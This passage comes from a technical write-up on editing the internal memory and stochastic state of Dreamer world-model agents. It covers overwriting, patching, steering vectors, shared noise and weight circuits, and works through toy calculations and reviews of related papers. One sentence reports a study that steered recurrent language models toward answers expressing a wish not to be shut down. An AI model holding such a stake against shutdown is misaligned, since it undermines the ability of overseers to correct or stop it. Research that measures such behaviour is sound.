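| Treatment of z | P(z = +1) after the edit | P(go left), unedited | P(go left), edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep the old draw | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.38 |
| redraw from the posterior | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.52 | +0.40 |
| redraw from the prior | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.78 | +0.56 |

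Keeping z fixed leaves the agent's representation of the present moment unchanged, so the change of 0.38 is a direct effect of the memory, h, on the actor.

Redrawing z from the posterior, as the agent does in normal operation, shows what it would do if it had the new memory and saw this image. The encoder uses h as well as the image, so the new memory makes z = +1 slightly more likely, which adds 0.02 to the effect.

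Redrawing from the prior shows what the agent would do using only the edited memory, without an image. The correct baseline for 0.78 is therefore 0.22, the value for the unedited memory without an image. Using 0.12, the value with the image, would attribute a change of 0.66 to the memory edit, although 0.10 of that comes from removing the image.

Keeping z and redrawing it from the posterior give almost the same answer here only because the sign is in view and largely determines the encoder's output. In most memory tasks, the sign is out of view when the agent has to choose. We can model this by giving the toy encoder x = 0, which represents a blank image. The posterior is then identical to the prior, and the unedited agent goes left with probability 0.22. Setting h to +0.5 raises this to 0.60 if the researcher keeps the old z, and to 0.78 if the model draws a new one. The direct effect of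 h is still 0.38, but the resulting change in z now adds 0.18. Two papers could therefore report 0.60 and 0.78 for the same edit on the same agent because one kept z and the other redrew it.

Surprise rises when the edited memory conflicts with the image. With the right-pointing sign in view, editing h raises surprise from 0.28 to 1.08 nats, because the prior now favours a left-pointing sign and the posterior does not. To detect this conflict, the researcher has to recompute both distributions from the edited h. If the software reuses distributions stored before the edit, it will still report 0.28 nats.

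Surprise alone doesn't show whether the edit worked. With the blank image, it is zero before and after the edit, although the action changes a lot. Surprise can also be high without a successful edit, since random numbers in h would probably make the forecast worse too. The two readings are most useful together with the decoded forecast, which shows what the model predicts from the edited memory.

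### Copying the whole memory, or part of it

Copying h from another run transfers everything the donor remembered. Besides the sign, this may include its position, speed, last few actions and how long the episode has lasted. If the recipient then turns left, the researcher has learned only that something in the donor's memory favours left, which is a much weaker finding than that the agent remembers the sign and acts on it.

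A matched donor removes most of this problem. If the donor run has the same maze, actions and random numbers, and differs only in the painted sign, then every difference between the two memories comes from the sign. The effect may still be indirect. For instance, the repainted sign might have changed what the memory holds about where the reward is likely to be.

With a matched donor, though, a researcher who copies all of h and redraws z from the posterior learns nothing that image editing couldn't show. In an RSSM, the past affects the present only through h, so the patched agent must behave exactly like an agent that saw the repainted sign in every past frame and the original sign in the current one. For the toy agent, both experiments give 0.52. Direct editing is worth doing when the researcher holds z fixed or copies only some of h's coordinates.

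Copying part of h helps to locate the memory of the sign, but the effects of copying each part separately need not add up to the effect of copying them together. Suppose the toy memory again consists of two numbers, both at −0.5, and this time the actor uses both, so that P(go left) = s(h₁ + h₂ + z). With z at −1, copying +0.5 into either number raises P(go left) from 0.12 to 0.27, a change of 0.15. Copying it into both raises P(go left) to 0.50, a change of 0.38, more than twice as much. If an action only flips when the probability passes one half, neither number alone would appear to matter.

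It therefore helps to run each test in reverse, by copying everything except the chosen part. If the chosen part holds the whole memory of the sign, copying the rest should have no effect. In this example, copying the rest has just as large an effect, which shows that it holds a second copy of the memory. Version 3's recurrent unit has eight blocks, so a researcher can test all 256 combinations of them. The researcher should confirm the best combination on new episodes, since the largest of 256 effects will be partly luck.

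*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect little from small patches. In that study, a probe could easily read how decided an agent was from its internal state during the last 12 tokens of its reasoning, but copying a low-dimensional part of that state from a donor never produced the donor's action. Copying the entire state did so in 20.8% of pairs at the best layer tested. This shows only that these edits did not reliably control the action; the agents may still use the information. Those agents are transformers, which can also get information about the past by looking back at their earlier text. An RSSM can't do this, so copying all of h should be a more complete replacement in Dreamer.

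### Changing the weights instead of the state

The most direct evidence on how Dreamer's memory affects its behaviour comes from edits to the network's weights. *SCAN* (2026), a paper on language models, distinguishes editing methods that modify a model's parameters from those that preserve them. In a Dreamer agent, overwriting the recurrent state h changes only one episode, because the agent resets its memory before the next, while a changed weight persists through every later episode.

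In the toy agent, a researcher could get a leftward memory by changing one weight, so that the next h is 0.8h − 0.2z instead of 0.8h + 0.2z. If z follows the sign, three frames of a right-pointing sign then bring h to about +0.5, and P(go left) rises from 0.12 to 0.52, as it did when the researcher overwrote h. But the change also reverses the memory of a left-pointing sign, which lowers P(go left) from 0.88 to 0.48, so anyone who tested only right-pointing signs would miss this and count the edit as a success.

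In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, a spotlight paper at a NeurIPS workshop, Sobotka (2025) looked for the parts of the agent that store memories and act on them. Sobotka concluded that the agent relies on sparse memory representations and on small subnetworks, or circuits. Some of these circuits kept full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters.

Sobotka found the circuits with a differentiable extraction method. Methods of this type typically leave the weights θ frozen and give each one a mask value m between 0 and 1. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask values to minimise

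task loss(m · θ) + λ · (sum of all m)

The first term rewards good performance, the second rewards removing weights, and λ sets the balance between them. Rounding every m to 0 or 1 at the end gives a binary mask, and the weights with a mask value of 1 make up the circuit.

A small share of the parameters can still affect a large share of h. A memory with 1,000 fully connected coordinates has a million recurrent weights, and 0.16% of those is 1,600, enough to touch every coordinate. So we can't conclude from the circuit result alone that copying a handful of coordinates would transfer a memory. Sobotka's separate finding that the memory representations are sparse gives more reason to think partial patches could work.

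The circuits are also sufficient to produce the behaviour, but this doesn't show that the full network uses them. Choosing which weights to remove is a form of training, and it can produce behaviour that the full network didn't have. Sobotka's results show that masks can do this. The circuits appear early in training, and applying them as binary masks improved agents that had not finished training, so the masks must have contributed something. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises the same concern about language models.

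Sobotka then used the circuits to edit the agent's behaviour with a gradient-based method, which succeeded in 90% of cases on average. This is strong evidence that the circuits can be used to control what the agent does, but weaker evidence about what the unedited agent remembers, because gradient descent can also create a new response that bypasses the old memory. The average success rate also doesn't show how much the edits disturbed other behaviour, a side effect that matters more if the edit is permanent.

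Masking weights and gradient-based model editing, in the usual sense of the term, both change parameters, so neither shows what a trained actor does when only the recurrent state h changes. A researcher could still use the circuits to choose which parts of h to edit. They could list the coordinates of h that a circuit's weights read and write, then copy only those from a matched donor, leaving every weight in the full network unchanged. If the agent then turned the other way, and copying all the remaining coordinates instead had no effect, the researcher would have used the circuit to locate the memory that the original agent uses.

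## What happens when the stochastic state is changed directly?

Overwriting the deterministic state h changes the agent's memory. A researcher can edit the stochastic state z by changing either the sampled value or the probabilities it is sampled from, and these two edits can change the actor's output by different amounts.

### Three ways to change z

"Editing z" can mean replacing the sampled value, changing the probabilities that the model samples from, or withholding the image so that z comes from the prior instead of the posterior. The table describes each edit and shows its results for the toy agent when h is −0.5 and the sign points right.

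| Edit | If z is Gaussian | If z is categorical | P(z = +1), toy | P(go left), toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 0.007 | 0.12 |
| replace the value | write in new real numbers | write in a new option for one or more variables | 1 | 0.50 |
| change the probabilities | shift the mean or the spread, then draw | change the odds of the options, here to even, then draw | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| use the prior | draw with the mean and spread predicted from h | draw with the odds predicted from h | 0.27 | 0.22 |

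A Gaussian draw has the form z = μ + σε, where μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. An inserted value is unusual if it lies many standard deviations from μ. In a long vector, μ itself is also unusual because most draws lie far from it. With 30 entries, the typical distance is about 5.5 standard deviations, measured across all entries together. A researcher who sets z to μ to avoid randomness therefore gives the actor a vector unlike those it normally receives.

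To measure how unlikely an edited categorical z is, the researcher can add up −ln(probability) over its variables and compare the total with that of ordinary draws. In the toy agent, z = +1 scores 5.0 nats under the posterior, which means the agent would draw it only about once in 150 tries. The agent's own draws average 0.04 nats.

In version 3, raising an option's score cannot guarantee that the option is drawn, because the uniform mixture gives every other option a little probability. However high the score, the option's probability cannot exceed 0.99 + 0.01/K, which is 0.9903 for K = 32 options. With 32 such variables, all of them take the intended option in at most 0.9903³² = 73% of draws. To force the whole vector, the researcher has to change the probabilities after the mixing step or overwrite the draw.

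Unlike overwriting z, switching to the prior removes only what the image added to the memory's forecast, so it has little effect when the forecast was already correct. A small effect therefore doesn't mean that the actor ignores z. With the toy memory at −1, as far right as it can go, switching to the prior raises P(go left) by only 0.03, but setting z to +1 raises it by 0.22.

If the agent runs on the prior for many steps, forecast errors also affect the result. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, compared version 3's predicted states with the states it inferred from the real observations. After ten steps on CartPole, where the agent swings up a pole and balances it, the R² was 0.95 for agents that received exact positions and speeds, but 0.64 for agents that received images. A drop in reward after withholding images could come from these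 errors as well as from the missing information.

### Overwriting z compared with repainting the sign

Setting the toy agent's z to +1 gives P(go left) = 0.50, and repainting the sign in one frame gave 0.48. The results are close because h is the same in both experiments and the toy encoder identifies the sign reliably. The repainted image makes z = +1 with probability 0.95, and overwriting z raises that to 1. Changing z shifts P(go left) by 0.38, so the 0.05 difference in probability accounts for the gap of 0.02.

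The gap between repainting the sign and overwriting z grows when the encoder's output is less certain. Suppose the sign is far away, so the image enters the toy encoder as x instead of 4x. Repainting the sign then makes z = +1 with probability s(−1 + 1) = 0.5, and P(go left) reaches only 0.31. Overwriting z still gives P(go left) = 0.50, because it bypasses the encoder.

Overwriting z can also have a smaller effect than editing the image. In a trained agent, repainting a sign may change several of z's variables, and a researcher may overwrite only one of them. Comparing the two experiments therefore helps to locate a problem. If only overwriting works, the encoder is probably failing to pass on information about the sign. If only repainting works, the researcher has probably missed part of the representation.

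If the researcher copies the whole of z from a run with the repainted image and the same h, the average action must equal that of the image edit, because the copied z is a draw from the posterior for the repainted image. As with h, direct editing adds information beyond the image edit only when the researcher copies part of the vector or inserts a value that no available image would produce.

### Why one draw is not evidence

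When the toy agent receives no image, two runs of the same unedited agent choose different actions about a third of the time. So if the action changes in a single edited run, the edit may not be the cause.

For a single decision, the remedy is to draw z many times and average the actor's probabilities. In the toy agent without an image, an average over 100 draws is typically off by about 0.02. Averaging one sampled action per draw instead would more than double that error, because sampling the action adds more randomness.

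Over many steps, each draw changes what follows, and the number of possible futures soon becomes too large to average well. Edited and unedited runs can instead share their random numbers. Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, define this method for world models that generate video. For the toy agent, it works as follows:

1. For every time step, store two random numbers between 0 and 1, u for drawing z and v for drawing the action.
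2. In both runs, set z to +1 if u is below P(z = +1), and go left if v is below P(go left).
3. Apply the edit in one run, and keep every stored number the same.

When the edit sets z to +1 and the random numbers are shared, the action changes from right to left in 38% of pairs and never from left to right. With separate random numbers, it changes from right to left in 44% of pairs and from left to right in 6%. The average effect is 38 percentage points in both cases, but the edit accounts for every change only when the random numbers are shared.

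For a Gaussian z, both runs use the same noise ε. For a categorical variable, Ma and colleagues also allow Gumbel noise, which adds a stored random number to each option's log-probability and picks the option with the largest total. They tie each number to its time step. A common programming mistake is to have both runs read from one stream of random numbers, so that if the edited run skips the draw of z, every later draw in that run uses the wrong number.

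*Twin Rollouts* illustrates the method only in a small grid world and leaves larger experiments for later work. Yao and colleagues have since applied it to version 3 of Dreamer, using the same prediction noise in the edited and unedited runs, but they scored the predicted images and not the agent's actions.

Using the same random numbers with and without an edit doesn't settle what would have happened in a particular run, because that also depends on how the program turns those numbers into samples. For example, an edit might change the probabilities of options A, B and C from 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to 0, 0.5 and 0.5. If the program orders the options A, B, C, draws with a random number below 0.5 change from A to B and the rest change from B to C, so every draw changes. In the order A, C, B, half of the draws change, and with Gumbel noise two thirds do. The probabilities are the same in all three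 cases. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that several noise models can fit the same dynamics. The average effect doesn't depend on the sampling method, so it is safer to report.

Sharing also doesn't always reduce the noise in a comparison. For outcomes E and U of the edited and unedited runs,

Var(E − U) = Var(E) + Var(U) − 2 Cov(E, U)

Sharing random draws between the two runs helps if the same draws raise or lower both outcomes, because the covariance is then positive. If an edit reverses the actor's response to z, draws that help one run hurt the other, and sharing them makes the estimate worse. Kim and colleagues derive a related condition for comparing actions during training, where the randomness that affects all actions alike must outweigh the randomness that affects them differently.

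Another test of noise sharing used a browser game in which a dinosaur avoids random obstacles. A diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, predicted what the next frame would have been after a different action. When it reused the noise inferred from the recorded frame, the obstacles differed from the recorded ones by 2.34 on a pixel measure, compared with 9.57 when it drew new noise. The action doesn't affect which obstacles appear, so the smaller difference indicates a more accurate prediction.

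### What the spread of z means

The actor receives one sample of z rather than the whole distribution, so a wide distribution does not by itself mean that the agent is uncertain. When the researcher gives the toy agent even odds of z = −1 and z = +1, P(go left) is 0.12 if the actor receives −1 and 0.50 if it receives +1. The average is 0.31, but no single decision has that probability. A trained actor could respond to the uncertainty of the prior, because the model computes the prior from h, which the actor also receives. It has no such access to the uncertainty that remains after the encoder has processed the current image.

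Changing the spread of z can change the average action even when the most probable z stays the same. Suppose the toy agent's z is Gaussian with a mean of −1. The average P(go left) is 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.22 with a standard deviation of 2. The average rises because P(go left) is already close to zero, so large negative draws lower it by less than large positive draws raise it.

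The width of the prior doesn't reliably measure how random the environment is, either. In *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Becker and Neumann (2022) argue that training an RSSM leads it to overestimate this randomness. In their example, a person claims to have a hamster in a box, but a cat jumps out. The sensible conclusion is that the person lied. But an RSSM infers each state without using later observations, so it can't revise its inference that the box held a hamster, and has to explain the cat by learning that hamsters sometimes turn into cats.

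Becker and Neumann checked this on a simple linear system whose true randomness they knew. The RSSM's training objective clearly overestimated this randomness, while an objective that used later observations recovered the right value. They suggest that the overestimate may help agents in practice by making them less dependent on an exact model. The test used Gaussian variables and left out the recurrent state, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in version 3. Still, the result is a reason for caution when replacing the posterior with the prior, because the edit may add more variety than the environment has.

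A narrow distribution can also be misleading. An RSSM has no explicit measure of the uncertainty that comes from too little training data, so it may predict a narrow distribution even in situations missing from that data.

A single draw also represents only one of several possible futures. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) tested whether imagining from several draws at once would train a better agent. Wong modified version 3 to use a Gaussian z and trained it to escape predators that switch at random between chasing and intercepting. A Gaussian forecast can average these two behaviors into one that never happens, so Wong kept several draws to try to preserve both.

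With two draws, the average score was −8.79, compared with −9.21 for the best agent with one draw (zero is perfect). That is a 4.5% improvement, with 28% lower variance, but the evidence for the gain is weak because it is smaller than the standard deviation across the five training runs (0.68 to 0.80). With four draws, the score was −9.43, and two variants that discarded unpromising futures scored −26.84 and −53.78. Wong suggests that two draws may suit a game with two predator strategies, but hasn't tested this on games with more.

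### Refining the state before acting

In the edits so far, the researcher chose the new value of z. Benfeghoul and colleagues instead had version 3 adjust its own state before each action, and tried two main objectives. One was to reduce surprise in the imagined future, which they estimated by decoding each predicted state into an image and encoding that image again. The other was to reduce differences among several networks' predictions of z from h. They used a penalty to discourage the new distribution over z from moving more than 1 nat from the original.

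The agent took ten gradient steps per action, each based on three imagined rollouts of 1, 3, 8 or 16 steps. Because each gradient step changed h and then recomputed z, a change in the action could come from either h or z.

The tasks were two 3D navigation games, the Atari game Alien, and a Y-shaped 3D maze where the agent had to reach a red box while avoiding obstacles. Reducing surprise made the decoded images more accurate in both navigation games and, to a lesser extent, in Alien. Rewards improved mainly for agents with little training. The published comparison probably overstates the method's benefit, because it shows results for the best rollout length for each objective and substitutes the standard agent's score wherever the difference was not significant.

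In the maze, Benfeghoul and colleagues compared episodes that began identically, and grouped them by how well the standard agent had done:

| Episodes | Share of all | Standard agent | Reducing surprise | Reducing disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| standard agent scored below 0.90 | 67% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| below 0.50 | 17% | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| below 0 | 4% | −0.20 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

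Across all episodes, refinement didn't help. The large gains appear only among episodes selected because the standard agent had done badly, where chance alone would produce some improvement. If a bad score was partly bad luck, almost any change to the run tends to bring the next score closer to the average. The refined agent scored about 0.6 in every selected group, however badly the standard agent had done, which fits this explanation. For the disagreement objective, the figures also imply that scores in the remaining third of episodes fell from about 0.94 to 0.73.

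Benfeghoul and colleagues interpret the pattern as a benefit in unfamiliar situations. One could test whether it is luck instead by adding a random change of the same size to h and checking whether the bad episodes improve just as much.

Later decision-time methods have also changed things other than the stochastic state z. *Dream-MPC* (2026) adds gradient-based planning to Dreamer, which improves candidate action sequences without changing the agent's estimate of the present. The planner is enough to explain any resulting change in the agent's actions, so the change provides little evidence of how the actor uses z.

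## When does adding a vector to the state work?

Copying a memory from another run requires a suitable donor for every moment the researcher wants to edit. With latent arithmetic, the researcher instead computes one vector in advance, such as the difference between states with a left-pointing sign and states with a right-pointing sign, and adds it to whatever state the agent is in. This can work only if roughly the same change produces the intended edit in all of those states, and if the sum is still a state that the actor and the recurrent network can handle.

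### Four ways to compute the vector

The edit has the form

new state = old state + α · v

where v is the vector and α sets the strength. Researchers obtain v in four main ways:

| Recipe | How to compute v | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| group means | average state when the sign points left, minus the average when it points right | the groups differ only in the sign, and one shift fits every state |
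| paired runs | state after repainting the sign, minus the original state, averaged over many pairs | one shift fits every state |
| probe direction | the weights of a linear probe for the sign, scaled to a chosen length | the actor uses the same numbers as the probe |
| low-rank basis | a mixture of a few directions fitted to many paired differences, in amounts that depend on the current state | the necessary shifts all lie close to those few directions |

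*Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) applies the group-means recipe to a language model. To make the text more positive, the researcher averages the vectors that produce positive sentences, subtracts the average for negative ones, multiplies the difference by a strength and adds the scaled vector to the model's activations.

Adding one fixed vector assumes that the same change is right for every state, a strong assumption that fails even in the toy agent. If the agent's memory h starts at zero, one frame of the sign brings it to +0.2 if the sign points left and −0.2 if it points right, a difference of 0.4. After three frames, the difference is 0.976. Suppose we compute the vector after three frames and add it to an agent that has seen a right-pointing sign for only one. Its memory jumps from −0.2 to +0.776, but a left-pointing sign would have brought it only to +0.2. With z at −1, P(go left)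 becomes 0.63 instead of 0.35.

Before averaging the paired differences, researchers can check how much they vary in length and direction. If they vary a lot in either, the average may not be right for any particular state. A low-rank basis allows for some variation, because the amount of each direction can change from state to state.

### A mean difference includes everything that differs

Suppose the toy memory has two numbers. The first, h₁, is +0.5 after a left-pointing sign and −0.5 after a right-pointing one. The second, h₂, is +0.5 when the agent walks along the left wall and −0.5 when it walks along the right. In the recorded episodes, the agent walks on the side the sign indicates 90% of the time. h₂ then averages +0.4 in the left-sign group and −0.4 in the right-sign group, so the group means differ by 1.0 in h₁ and 0.8 in h₂.

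Now suppose the actor reads only the wall, so that P(go left) = s(2h₂ + z), where h₂ starts at −0.5 and z is −1. Adding the vector raises h₂ to +0.3 and P(go left) from 0.12 to 0.40. The researcher might conclude that the agent acts on its memory of the sign, even though this actor never reads that memory.

Paired runs avoid the mistake. If the researcher repaints the sign and replays the same actions, the agent walks along the same wall in both runs. The difference between the runs is 1.0 in h₁ and zero in h₂, and adding it leaves P(go left) at 0.12. Balancing the groups so that each sign has equally many frames from each wall has the same effect.

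A probe can also separate the two features. Here h₁ predicts the sign perfectly, so a least-squares probe gives h₂ no weight. More generally, if both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ, the direction that best separates them is

Σ⁻¹ (μ_left − μ_right)

where μ is the average state of a group. The inverse covariance corrects for coordinates that vary together within a group. If the coordinates vary independently and by equal amounts, the correction changes nothing and the probe direction is the mean difference. But a probe can still rely on a number that the actor ignores, as in the earlier example of editing h with a probe.

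*A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, a blog post by orikabeli, informally compares the two recipes on LeWorldModel, the model that predicts image representations instead of pixels. orikabeli edited ten frames of Push-T, a task in which a round arm pushes a T-shaped block. Small networks trained to read positions and angles from the model's representation measured how much each edit moved its target compared with everything else.

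Mean differences reached a ratio of only about 2 when used to move the arm. Directions from ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, consistently did better and moved the arm's reading by 60 to 340 pixels. Copying part of the representation from another frame also worked, with a ratio of up to 5.49, but only after orikabeli chose donor frames in which the block had the same angle.

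None of the methods could move the block without also moving the arm. orikabeli attributes this to the training data, where the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so the encoder never had to represent the two separately. If so, better groups or a better probe wouldn't help, because the correlation is in the model. Retraining on frames with independently placed arms and blocks would test this explanation, but the post proposes that experiment without running it. The results come from ten frames and no actor, so they can't show which recipe will work best on Dreamer, but they are a reason to compare the recipes there.

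### The cheese vector

Adding a vector to the internal state has changed the actions of a reinforcement learning agent, though not a Dreamer agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional network that navigates mazes to reach a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was placed elsewhere after training, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

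Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without the cheese. At a layer about halfway through the network, they subtracted the activations without the cheese from those with it, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the agent ignored the cheese.

The vector represented cheese at a particular location, not cheese in general. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two tiles of where it was in the first maze. This fits the layout of the layer, which has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. Eleven of the channels are active at the location of the cheese, so subtracting the vector removes cheese from one place on the map.

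At a point where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, copying these eleven channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most probable action in 40% of 200 mazes. In the control, which copied them from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the most probable action still changed in 11%, so part of the effect did not depend on the cheese's location.

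One of the paper's authors later predicted, in an online discussion, that the cheese vector would probably replicate in DreamerV3. The prediction is untested and assumed the same deep convolutional network, and the author said they did not know Dreamer's algorithm well. In Dreamer, the convolutional layers belong to the encoder, so subtracting a cheese vector there would not remove any information about the cheese that h carries from earlier frames. A researcher could compute separate cheese vectors for the encoder, h and z, and their effects might differ.

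### Arithmetic on a Gaussian z

Addition is straightforward for the Gaussian z of version 1. Adding v to the sampled value gives the same result as adding v to the mean μ and reusing the noise ε:

(μ + σε) + v = (μ + v) + σε

Adding a vector v to a Gaussian z gives a valid z, but it may be a very unusual one. In the Gaussian version of the toy agent, suppose h is −0.5 and z has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding 2 moves the mean to +1 and raises the average P(go left) from 0.13 to 0.50. But 2 is four standard deviations, so the encoder would almost never produce a value near +1 from this image. Dividing each entry of v by the σ of the matching entry of z gives the size of the edit in standard deviations.

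### Arithmetic on a bounded h

Adding a vector can push coordinates of h outside their normal range of −1 to 1. In the toy agent, the difference between a left-leaning memory of +0.5 and a right-leaning one of −0.5 is 1.0. Adding this difference to a memory of −0.5 gives an ordinary memory of +0.5, but adding it to +0.2 gives 1.2, which is a memory the agent can't have.

If a coordinate is 0.2 and the researcher adds 1.0, cutting the result off at 1 keeps it in range but reduces the edit to 0.8. In a long vector, only some coordinates will hit the limit, so the edit changes direction as well as length. The researcher should therefore measure the edit after the cutoff.

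Another option is to stretch the scale before adding. The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, maps the range from −1 to 1 onto all real numbers, so the researcher can compute

new h = tanh( artanh(h) + v )

with v also computed on the stretched scale. For memories of +0.5 and −0.5, v is 1.10. Adding it to −0.5 again gives +0.5, and adding it to +0.2 gives 0.86. Every coordinate now stays in range, but the combination may still be one that the agent never visits. The Mahalanobis distance and the nearest recorded states remain useful checks.

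### Arithmetic on a categorical z

From version 2 on, the networks receive each variable in z as a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The average of many one-hot vectors is a list of frequencies. Suppose a variable has two options, and its average is (0.9, 0.1) for left-pointing signs and (0.2, 0.8) for right-pointing ones. The mean difference is (0.7, −0.7). Adding it to the sample (0, 1) gives (0.7, 0.3), and adding it to (1, 0) gives (1.7, −0.7). Neither result is a possible sample, and the second isn't a list of probabilities.

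Adding a vector makes sense on log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of an option's probability to the probability of the alternatives. Adding δ multiplies the odds by e^δ, and any result corresponds to a valid probability. The model can then draw a one-hot sample from the new distribution.

In the toy agent's starting state, the posterior log-odds of z = +1 are −5. Adding different amounts gives:

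| Added to the log-odds | P(z = +1) | P(go left) | Surprise, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.50 | 1.27 |

Adding 5 makes −1 and +1 equally likely, so about half of the samples flip from −1 to +1 and P(go left) averages 0.31. Feeding the actor the average code, z = 0, instead gives P(go left) = s(−1) = 0.27. The two results differ because the actor is not linear, so its output for the average code is not the average of its outputs.

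The effect of adding a vector isn't proportional to its size. The first 2.5 raises P(go left) by 0.03, and the next 2.5 raises it by 0.16. If the encoder gives one value of z a probability close to 1, adding a moderate vector may change very few samples of z, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that z doesn't affect the actor. Reporting P(z = +1) along with the action shows whether the edit changed z.

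Surprise is a poor warning of a bad edit here. Adding 5 makes the state fit the image less well but lowers surprise from 0.28 to 0.12 nats, because it moves the posterior closer to the memory's uncertain forecast.

In the toy encoder, repainting the sign in the current frame always changes the log-odds by 8, whatever the memory contains. Adding 8 to the log-odds therefore gives exactly the same result as repainting, and a paired difference computed at one moment is correct at every other moment. In a trained encoder, the change may vary from moment to moment. Comparing the posterior logits before and after repainting at several moments would show how much.

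In version 3, the effect also depends on whether the researcher adds the vector before or after the model mixes in 1% of a uniform distribution. If a variable has 32 options and the network's raw log-odds for one of them are −20, the mixing raises that option's probability to about 0.0003, or log-odds of about −8. Adding 8 after the mixing makes the option about as likely as all the others together. Adding 8 before the mixing raises the raw log-odds only to −12, so the option's probability after mixing is still about 0.0003. Yao and colleagues made fitted edits of this kind to version 3, adding to the logits of the prior.

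### Adding vectors in two places

Experiments on recurrent language models suggest that the effects of adding one vector to h and another to z will not simply add up. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested mean-difference vectors on Mamba and RWKV, two language models that keep a compressed memory of the text instead of looking back at all of it. They added the vectors to the activations passed between layers, to the memory, or to both.

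Both kinds of edit changed how often the models gave answers that showed a particular behaviour, such as a wish not to be shut down. In the smaller model, a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, editing the activations changed the probability of such answers by at most 0.15. Using both edits together had a slightly larger effect than using one alone, but less than the sum of the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest that editing the activations already changes the memory, so the second edit partly repeats the first.

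The toy agent behaves similarly when the sign is out of view and P(go left) starts at 0.22. Adding 1 to h before the draw of z raises P(go left) by 0.56, and adding 2 to the log-odds of z raises it by 0.18. Doing both raises it by 0.64, which is less than the sum of the separate effects. The edit to h already makes z = +1 likely, so the edit to z has less left to change. A paper that reports a combined edit to h and z should therefore also report the effect of each edit alone.

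### A stronger push has a larger effect in almost any direction

Researchers often increase α step by step and check whether the output changes more. Zhang (2026) did this with probe directions in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, a study of two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS divides each image into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next image by diffusion.

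In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND. A probe on the raw pixels failed completely, so the models had made this information easier to read. Probes for the paddle's position reached an R² above 0.99, but so did a probe on the raw pixels, which makes that result less informative.

Zhang scaled each probe direction to length 1, multiplied it by α and added it to the activations in layer 5 of IRIS. Zhang then measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the edit. The divergence increased with α, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. At α = 40, it was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang reports these results only for IRIS on Breakout, so the evidence that DIAMOND uses its probe directions is weaker.

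The correlation is weak support for Zhang's conclusion that IRIS uses the directions to make predictions. For small edits, the divergence grows roughly with the square of α in any direction that affects the output. If the values of α are evenly spaced from zero, α and α² have a correlation of 0.96 to 0.97. A random direction could therefore produce the same correlation, and Zhang does not report a comparison with one.

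The divergence also doesn't show what changed. It would rise whether the predicted paddle moved the right way, moved the wrong way or became noise. A better test would decode the predicted tokens and check whether the paddle moved in the intended direction while the ball stayed where it was.

The larger effect for the paddle is also hard to interpret, because an edit of length 40 may be large compared with the normal variation in states along one direction and modest along another. Choosing α so that both edits correspond to the same distance on the screen would make the comparison fairer. These results cover only the model's predictions, with no actor involved, so they don't show what an agent would do.

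### A four-direction patch on a recurrent model

The most thorough test of latent arithmetic on a recurrent world model is in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, by Yang Liu and Yuming Chen. Their model predicts the motion of two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena. It receives noisy positions and velocities instead of images, and most of the time it has no input and relies on its memory.

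The model's state has 192 numbers and combines the memories of gated recurrent units with a part that comes from a posterior when there is an observation and from a prior otherwise. This resembles an RSSM, but the model draws no random samples. It also has no actor, and every action in the experiments is zero. The study therefore measures predictions and provides no direct evidence about how Dreamer chooses actions.

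Liu and Chen first established what a correct edit should do. At step 7, they changed one component of one disc's velocity in the observation, for example its horizontal speed, and let the model encode the result. They then ran the model forward and compared its predictions with a simulator that had made the same change. Only after the model had passed this test did they try to reproduce the effect by editing the state:

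1. For 1,024 training cases, subtract the original state from the state after the edited observation.
2. Use singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the differences, and keep the first r directions.
3. Fit a linear map that takes the current positions and velocities and the requested change, and outputs how much of each direction to add.
4. For a new case, add the resulting vector to the state once.
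5. Let the model predict the next 12 steps without any observations or further edits.

With the map in step 3, you can make a new edit without an edited observation, but you need the discs' true positions and velocities, which the researchers took from the simulator.

A case counted as a success only if the edited velocity, derived quantities such as the distance between the discs, and the later trajectory were all accurate. The other positions and velocities also had to stay the same at the moment of the edit, and the motion had to be physically consistent. At least 80% of cases had to succeed in each of two groups: runs with no later contact, and runs where contact would have occurred without the edit and the edit changed the trajectory.

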